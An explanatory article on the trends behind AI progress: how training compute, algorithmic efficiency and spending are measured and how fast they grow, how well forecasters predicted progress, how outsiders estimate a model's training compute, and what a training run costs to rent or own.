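# Compute, algorithms and investment: tracking the trends behind unexpected AI progress

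## The three inputs to AI progress and what counts as a surprise

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve largely because developers spend more money on them, use more computing power to build them, and get more out of each unit of it. Several research groups estimate how fast these three inputs grow, and forecasters use the estimates to project what future systems will be able to do. Many forecasters have underestimated what the systems went on to achieve, though some have overestimated it. Most published growth estimates concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

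### Training and how researchers count it

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight or parameter. Training sets the weights. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model assigns to the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The model's average error at this task is its loss, so a lower loss means better prediction.

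A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip makers quote FLOP per second, which measures speed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on an influential forecast. That chip would need more than three years to perform that many. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which would take the same chip over 3,000 years.

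Developers therefore split the work among many chips, and they train in two broad stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Developers may show it selected examples of good answers, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Post-training used to take a small share of the compute budget, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computation at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Counting only pre-training compute leaves out the compute used for both.

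### From money to capability

A developer's budget buys or rents chips, and the chips supply training compute. Leaving aside the time when chips sit idle or run below full speed, the quantities multiply:

training compute = spending on chips × chip speed per dollar × length of the training run

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability developers get per unit of training compute. It rises when they find better training methods or better data. If a new method matches an old model's performance with a third of the compute, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to one of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old method. Forecasters call this adjusted figure effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year.

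Some accounts divide the inputs differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, lists compute, algorithms and data. In the chain above, the amount of data affects training compute, because more text takes more operations to process, and the quality of data counts toward algorithmic efficiency, because better text helps the model improve more per operation.

More effective compute lowers the loss, and a model with a lower loss is usually more capable. The link between loss and capability is the least predictable step in this chain. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that loss falls predictably as models grow and that performance across many tasks tends to improve as it falls, but that a specific ability can stay near zero and then appear abruptly. The paper compares this to the difference between predicting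 seasonal averages and predicting the weather on a given day.

### A simple scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and measured the loss of each. As long as neither the size of the model nor the amount of data held it back, the loss followed a power law:

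L = a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that the researchers fit to their results. The value of a depends on the units and on how the text is cut into tokens, so it has no deeper meaning. The exponent b measures how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated b at about 0.050 when compute is divided well between model size and data.

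With that exponent, increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. The table applies the formula to an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 4.00.

| Training compute | Loss | Fall from the row above | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4.00 | – | 1.8% |
| 10× | 3.57 | 0.43 | 2.8% |
| 100× | 3.18 | 0.39 | 4.2% |
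| 1,000× | 2.83 | 0.35 | 5.9% |
| 10,000× | 2.52 | 0.31 | 8.0% |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same 11%. Because the loss is smaller each time, the reduction in points shrinks, from 0.43 to 0.31, while each step needs ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (roughly a million) times the compute.

The last column restates the same results as probabilities. Loss here is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L). This probability rises by more with each row. Progress across the same models seems to slow down when measured by loss and speed up when measured by probability. It therefore helps to check a chart's scale before reading a trend from it.

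Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − b·log C, a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. Straight lines are easy to extend. Ganguli and colleagues argue that scaling laws lower the risk of investing in large models, since a developer can estimate the general result before paying for the training run.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data but noted that the loss must level off before it reaches zero, because text is never fully predictable. Later versions of the law therefore add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 treatment of deep learning theory, writes the law as L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses. It also treats the law as a local description of experiments, with slopes that differ from one setting to another, so a fit to small models is evidence about much larger ones, but not a guarantee.

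### Growth rates

Published growth rates come in several forms. Some sources give a yearly multiple, some a doubling time, and others orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, one order of magnitude being a factor of ten. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

OOM per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in months = 12 × log 2 ÷ log g

For g = 5, the logarithm is 0.70 and the doubling time is 12 × 0.301 ÷ 0.699, or about 5.2 months. Growth of 5× a year is therefore the same as 0.7 OOM a year or doubling every 5.2 months. Training compute for frontier language models has grown at this rate since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organization Epoch AI updated in November 2026. The other rows below use figures from the same dashboard.

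| Growth per year | OOM per year | Doubling time | What grows at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years | AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 |
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |
| 3.5× | 0.54 | 6.6 months | Cost of training |
| 5× | 0.70 | 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 |

Growth of 200% a year means that a quantity triples each year, and growth of 30% means that it rises by a factor of 1.3. The number of years matters even more, since growth of 5× a year gives a factor of 125 after three years and about 3,100 after five. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contains both a 125-fold and a roughly 3,000-fold increase in training compute by 2030, and two extra years of growth at that rate would produce the difference.

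When inputs multiply, their growth factors also multiply, and their orders of magnitude (OOMs) add. Training costs rise 3.5× a year and chips deliver 1.49× as much compute per dollar each year, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2× a year. This is close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 5×, although the periods do not match exactly. Growth in effective compute also depends heavily on algorithmic efficiency, the input that researchers know least well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the historical growth of algorithmic efficiency at 2× to 6× a year. Combined with 5× growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 10× to 30× a year, or 1,000× to 27,000× over three years.

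### Who keeps the records

Epoch AI covers the inputs most fully, with estimates of training compute, chip sales, data centers and costs. It also combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. MIT FutureTech, a research group, studies how much of the progress in computing comes from better algorithms and how much from better hardware.

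METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what models can do by their time horizon, which is the length of task they can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months over the six years to 2025, or grew about 3.3× a year.

The forecasts need collecting too. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a standing panel of more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the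 research organization RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts, meaning forecasts old enough to check, among the field's main weaknesses.

### What counts as a surprise

Researchers can measure a surprise as an outcome outside the range, or far from the median, of forecasts recorded beforehand. Public astonishment is a poor guide to surprise in this sense. The press called ChatGPT "shocking" and "mind-blowing" when it appeared in late 2022. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Alexander compared that reaction with a 2016 survey in which the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones. Their median date for an AI that could write a high-school history essay was 2023, and Alexander judges that AI reached the milestone that year. When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with mostly new respondents, the median was 2025. So AI reached the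 milestone on time according to the 2016 survey but two years early according to the 2022 survey. A claim that AI progress was surprising therefore means little unless it specifies whose forecast it uses and when that forecast was made.

Forecasters sometimes predict fast progress accurately. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score before a survey of forecasts for 2025 was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's o3 model. The median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Progress can also be slower than predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The direction of the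 error depends partly on who is forecasting. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

AI progress may exceed a forecast because the inputs grew faster than the forecaster expected. In a late 2022 tournament described by the blog Planned Obsolescence, experts and superforecasters both predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. By early 2026, frontier runs already cost about $500 million in computing alone, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anyone who relied on the tournament figure would have underestimated AI progress, even with a perfect understanding of how capability depends on compute.

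Small errors in a growth rate can throw a forecast off by as much. Astral Codex Ten traces the main error in a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by 30% a year and which grew by about 200%. Cotra's figures for spending and chip prices were close. After five years, efficiency growing at 200% a year would be about 65 times higher than if it had grown at 30%.

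A forecaster may also predict the inputs correctly and still underestimate progress, because the inputs yield more than expected. Ganguli and colleagues report that the version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly 8% of the time, while the version with 175 billion did so 80% of the time. Someone who knew the larger model's exact size in advance, but had only the smaller models' scores, could easily have predicted a score that was far too low.

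Other misses come from forecasters who ignored a trend that was already visible. The 2022 survey asked about some milestones that AI had already reached. One was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which Alexander dates to 2019, but the experts' median answer was 2027. Alexander suspects that many respondents had no model of progress and named a number of years that sounded reasonable. The evidence partly fits this suspicion. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six years later if respondents had always named the same number of years.

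To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs forecasts that state their assumptions about inputs. The researcher can then replace the assumed growth in spending and compute with the real figures. If the corrected forecast matches the outcome, the inputs account for the original error. A prediction of a test score alone doesn't allow this check. Algorithmic efficiency is hard to separate out even when the records are good, because researchers can't count it directly as they can dollars or chips. They infer it from performance, by observing that a newer model matches an older one with less compute. When a training run turns out better than expected, one analyst can therefore record faster growth in an input while another records a higher yield from the same input.

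## Estimating how much compute trained a model, and how fast the amount grows

Developers can count training compute directly, unlike algorithmic efficiency, but they seldom publish the count. Outside researchers therefore estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and the length of the training run. If they know neither, they can make a rougher estimate from the model's test scores.

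### Counting operations

A model processes a token by multiplying numbers by its weights and adding up the results. This forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP. During training, a backward pass then works out how to adjust the weights. For each layer, the chips calculate how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four FLOP per parameter. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the ratio of two to one varies somewhat with the design but works well in practice. The total is six FLOP per parameter for each token:

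training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to *Compute FLOPs*, an online reference page. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

If a developer goes through the same text more than once, each pass counts again.

Some designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, need a different parameter count. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many parallel blocks, so researchers count only the parameters that are active for a given token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 235 billion parameters would give about 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly eleven times as much.

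The formula also counts parameters that aren't used in arithmetic, such as the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. This matters mostly for small models. Epoch AI calculated the training compute layer by layer for the original Transformer, the 2017 Google model whose design most language models still follow, and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is over a third too high.

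Reinforcement learning causes a different problem. Much of its compute goes to generating trial answers, which takes only forward passes, at two FLOP per parameter per token. Researchers can't infer the number of trial answers from the size of the pre-training data.

### Counting chips and time

The other method needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

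Utilization is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. An Nvidia H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit number format, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting. If 10,000 of them run for 90 days at 40% utilization, they perform

10,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

or about a hundred times the training compute of GPT-3.

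Utilization is usually the least certain of the four numbers. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and developers can't always divide the work evenly among the chips. The examples that Epoch AI collected include 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that set out to raise utilization, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, gives a typical range of 30% to 50% for large runs. That range puts the estimate for the 10,000 chips between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

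The number format can cause a larger error. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits. Among the chips that AI papers reported using in 2021, the average peak speed was 5.7 times higher in 16-bit formats than in 32-bit formats. Newer chips also offer 8-bit formats, which typically double the speed again. If the developer doesn't name the format, an outsider can easily pick the wrong peak speed from the data sheet. For MedBERT, a medical language model that trained for one week on a single chip, Epoch AI estimates that this uncertainty alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. Epoch AI counts an operation as one FLOP in every format, so a developer who switches to 8-bit training can report more compute from the same chips, although each operation is less precise.

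For well-known models, the inputs sometimes come from leaks. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion FLOP per second, so the chips could have performed at most 6.1 × 10²⁵ to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would mean the chips ran at a plausible 31% to 35% of their peak.

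### How large the errors are

Researchers can check one method against the other when they have enough information for both. OpenAI's influential 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, did this for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that trained for five to six days on two graphics chips. The chip time gives about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at an assumed utilization of 33%, and counting the operations gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷. For four other systems, the two estimates differed by roughly 10% to 50%. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

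Researchers have too little information about many recent models to use either method. In these cases, Epoch AI uses models whose training compute is known to fit a curve for each benchmark, relating score to compute. It uses each curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the new model's score, then takes the median across all benchmarks. To test the procedure, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

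Estimates from test scores are also too high for models with better algorithms, which score higher for the same compute. Epoch AI limits this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, and it doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers can't use these estimates to study how capability depends on compute, because calculating them requires assuming that relationship. Epoch AI flags them in its database so that other researchers can leave them out.

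The database sorts its estimates into three grades. With 90% confidence, a "confident" estimate should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. The manual uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. Epoch AI's figures for the same model differ between publications. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, its long-run trend data have 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 6.4 × 10²⁵, less than a third as much. For xAI's Grok 3, the trend data have 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the list has 4.6 × 10²⁶.

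Each of these estimates covers the training of a single model, but developers also use a great deal of compute on other things. According to media reports that Epoch AI summarizes, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or answering users. Estimates of training compute therefore understate the compute used to develop a model, and they could entirely miss a shift from large final runs to more experiments.

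### Fitting a trend

To measure growth, researchers first decide which models to include. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log₁₀ C = p + q·t

Here C is a model's training compute, t is its publication date in years, and p and q are constants. The slope q is the growth in orders of magnitude per year, so compute grows by a factor of 10^q each year. They calculate an interval for the slope from the scatter of the models around the line.

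For its longest trend, Epoch AI selected models that met at least one of its notability criteria and had a compute estimate and a known date from 2010 onward, which left 428 of more than 2,700. Its headline figure for growth is 4.4× a year, though its table of results gives 4.7×, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. The models scatter widely around the trend line, and publication date accounts for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. In 2023 alone, the estimates differ by a factor of about a billion, from 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for PeptideBERT, a small biology model, to 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

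With so many models, random errors in individual estimates have little effect on the slope. Errors that drift in one direction are more serious, because a larger sample doesn't remove them. Suppose estimates are accurate at the start of a five-year period but gradually rise to three times the true value by the end. Researchers would then measure growth of 5× a year when the true rate was 4×. The interval doesn't cover this kind of error, and Epoch AI states that it assumes its estimates are unbiased.

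The choice of models and dates has produced quite different growth rates:

| Source | Models included | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older well-known results | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | 2 years |
| OpenAI | Well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time | 2012–2017 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable models in all fields | 2010–2025 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
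| Epoch AI | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months for training compute was for years the best-known figure in the field, but it covers an unusual period. Before 2012, researchers rarely trained neural networks on graphics chips, and from 2012 to 2014 most of the large results came from training on one to eight of them. Part of the growth that followed came from researchers learning to use many chips at once. OpenAI thought the trend might continue for several more years but warned that cost would eventually limit it.

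The result also depends heavily on the model at the end of the period. OpenAI found that training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind published in October 2017. That implies about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰, over 200 times less. With Epoch AI's figure, compute doubled only every 5.8 months between the two systems.

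The same disagreement affects the estimated growth between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, which appeared 31 months later. By OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used about twice as much compute, which would mean growth had slowed sharply. Epoch AI's figure implies an increase of almost 480 times, or a doubling every 3.5 months. Measuring directly from AlexNet to GPT-3 avoids the problem and gives growth of about 5.7× a year. Growth rates measured over long periods are more reliable because one bad estimate has less effect on the slope.

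Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×) in a narrower group, the language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they appeared. This growth rate suits questions about the largest training runs better than one for all notable models, because it excludes small specialized models that could lower it. It doesn't necessarily describe the most capable models, which since 2023 have often not been the ones trained with the most compute.

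### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Compute per training run grows when developers use more chips, buy faster ones or run them for longer. Epoch AI estimated the growth in run length from 38 models published since 2020 that were among the five largest at release and had a known training time. Run length grew 1.4× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×, which Epoch AI calculated by refitting the trend to many random resamples of the models. If total compute grew 5× a year, more and faster chips account for the remaining growth of about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4).

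Peak speeds offer a rough way to divide this remainder. In 2020 OpenAI trained an image model, ImageGPT, on Nvidia V100 chips with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second. By 2025 the standard chip was the H100, with 989 trillion. Chips therefore became 7.9 times faster in five years, or 1.5× a year, which leaves growth of about 2.4× a year for the number of chips per run:

1.4 (longer runs) × 1.5 (faster chips) × 2.4 (more chips) ≈ 5

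On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for a little over half of the growth, faster chips for a quarter and longer runs for a fifth. This assumes that utilization stayed the same. Epoch AI found weak evidence that it has risen but considered the data poor and the effect small. The split also depends on the starting year. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, compared with the fifth calculated from figures since 2020.

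These proportions matter for future growth because the three sources have different limits. More chips cost more money, and faster chips depend on progress in the chip industry. Longer runs eventually stop making economic sense, because the chips and methods used in a very long run are out of date by the time it ends.

### Why the record has become harder to read

From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number generation. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took about ten times as much as GPT-4 by Epoch AI's higher estimate. GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact numbers are uncertain. That would make it the first GPT model to use less than its immediate predecessor.

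Epoch AI attributes the fall to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. A developer who had needed 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for post-training would now need only 10 and 1. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have required more experiments and more time, and competitors were already ahead of OpenAI at coding.

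Savings of this kind can't continue for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would nearly triple total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected total training compute to start growing again, and GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5.

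Post-training also makes it less clear what training compute should include. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. Developers may also continue pre-training an existing model and release it under a new version number, so that several models share most of one long run. Anyone counting new models would then count one large run as several.

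The models trained with the most compute are no longer necessarily the most capable. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew much faster over the same period. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times as much as GPT-4, but Transformer reports that testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Using the growth of the largest runs to explain the best models' progress in this period would therefore overstate the contribution of compute.

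In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that no leading AI company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. They called their uncertainty extremely wide, because companies disclose so little that a larger run could have gone unnoticed. Their judgment seems to conflict with the estimate for Grok 4, which is 2.4 times Epoch AI's higher figure for GPT-4.5. They may not have counted xAI among the leading companies. The difference is also within the likely error, since even estimates that Epoch AI grades as confident can be off by a factor of three. But if Epoch AI's lower figure for GPT-4.5 is right, Grok 4 used almost eight times as much compute, which would contradict their judgment.

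| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ or 4.6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ or 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Very likely less than GPT-4.5 |

A shortage of chips explains part of the pause. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips and that OpenAI had around 500,000 in total at the start of 2025. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s would take almost five months to finish such a run. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

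The shortage had eased for at least some companies by the end of 2025. Lee (2025) calculated how many GPT-4-scale runs a single site could complete in a month in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Twenty such runs add up to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the site could have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 in five or six weeks. Having enough chips for a larger run is therefore no longer much evidence that a company carried one out.

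### What developers disclose

Even before the pause, few developers reported their training compute. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Only one of them, Inflection AI's Inflection-2, had a figure taken directly from the developer's announcement. For eight others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI gave no figure and inferred only that they had passed the threshold. It couldn't tell whether another 22 models had passed it.

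The gaps have grown since. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) found that half of the models in the chart by the research publication Our World in Data had no compute estimate as of December 2026. Developers had not reported a figure for any of the leading models, and almost none of those from the past year had even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie points out that the companies already know the numbers because they need them for reports to regulators.

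Missing models can bias a trend as well as weaken it. In Epoch AI's long-run data, the largest model released after Grok 4 is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of the others are also models whose developers publish their size and data, and GPT-5 is absent. A line through these points would show compute falling, but only because the most secretive developers also tend to do the largest training runs. In November 2026 Epoch AI still put growth at 5× a year, but well into that year the largest run it knew of was Grok 4, from July 2025, so the figure describes the years up to 2025 much better than 2026.

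In November 2026, OpenAI published the pre-training loss of its models over time, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) did the same for Anthropic in December. A loss curve shows how well pre-training worked, but it leaves out reinforcement learning and can't by itself show whether an improvement came from more compute or better algorithms. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how the company divides its compute among uses.

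Anthropic also gave an upper limit for some of its models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that most Claude models from 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, and many used considerably less. Some of these were the most capable models available when they were released, so Anthropic reached the frontier in 2026 with at most a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, from about a year earlier.

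The statement also provided a rare test of outside estimates. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, had previously guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of its Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov now thinks that several of them used less than 10²⁶, which would make the earlier guess more than three times too high for those models. Part of the error may come from the number format, since Nesov had assumed 8-bit training and now considers 16-bit more likely.

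Anthropic's limit applies to most of its models, so its largest could have used more compute. Nesov uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses that a larger pre-training run, which Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, will use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4 onward, it would pass 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by January 2027.

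## Pricing a training run

The number of chips in a run and the length of the run also determine most of its cost. How researchers put a price on them depends on what they want to know. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, used three methods:

| Method | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rental price | Market rent for the chips | What would someone without chips pay to repeat the run? |
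| Amortized cost | Value the hardware loses during the run, plus electricity | What did the run cost a developer that owns its chips? |
| Full development cost | All compute used to develop the model, including experiments, plus research staff | What did it cost to create the model? |

### Renting the chips

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A training run that uses 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 90 days performs about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and takes 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours. An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the run costs about $64 million.

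Other measures of the H100's rental price give quite different totals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares rents in completed deals with advertised rates, which are higher. Amazon's list price for prepaid blocks of time is higher still, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), whose figures date from an October 2026 update. Customers who commit for a year pay less, though SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contract prices rose almost 40% in five months.

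| Price measure | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | 1.70 | $37 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | 2.35 | $51 million |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | $59 million |
| Implied rental price, November 2026 | 2.95 | $64 million |
| Median advertised rate, October 2026 | 3.53 | $76 million |
| Amazon list price, October 2026 | 5.97 | $129 million |

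Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that real prices can be well below the public ones. They therefore used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even for developers who may have rented for less time. Prices also depend on the date. In the second half of 2023, the index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stood at $6.62. At that price, the same run would have cost $143 million.

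### Owning the chips

A developer that buys its chips still has them after the run, but they are worth less because newer chips offer more performance for the money. Cottier and colleagues count this loss as the hardware cost of the run. They assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the rate at which chips had been improving, so that it keeps about 72% of its value after one year. The cost then takes two steps:

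value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × age in years)

hardware cost ≈ value at start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, turns chip-hours into chip-years. The factor 0.14 × ln 10, or about 0.322, is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value when the run begins. Because the rate applies to a shrinking value, the loss over a full year would be 28% rather than 32%, but over 90 days the difference is small.

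A server with eight H100s costs at least $400,000 in 2026, according to the cloud vendor Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive*, which is $50,000 per chip. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the network connecting the servers makes up 19% of the price of a cluster, which brings the total to about $61,700 per chip. If the hardware is new, the run uses up

$61,700 × 2,466 chip-years × 0.322 ≈ $49 million

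Electricity adds about $2 million. This assumes that each chip and its share of the server draw up to 1.3 kilowatts, that average power use is 75% of the maximum, that cooling and power distribution add 10%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. The total is $51 million if the hardware is new, or about $37 million if the developer bought it a year before the run.

Renting at $2.95 an hour therefore costs 25% more than using new hardware and 70% more than using year-old hardware. Cottier and colleagues found a larger gap, with rental estimates about twice the amortized ones on average. Rent has to cover the cloud company's profit and the hours when its chips have no customer. It also has to cover the data center building, maintenance, operating staff and loan interest, which the amortized estimate leaves out. Developers who own their chips pay these costs too, so owning saves less than the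 gap suggests.

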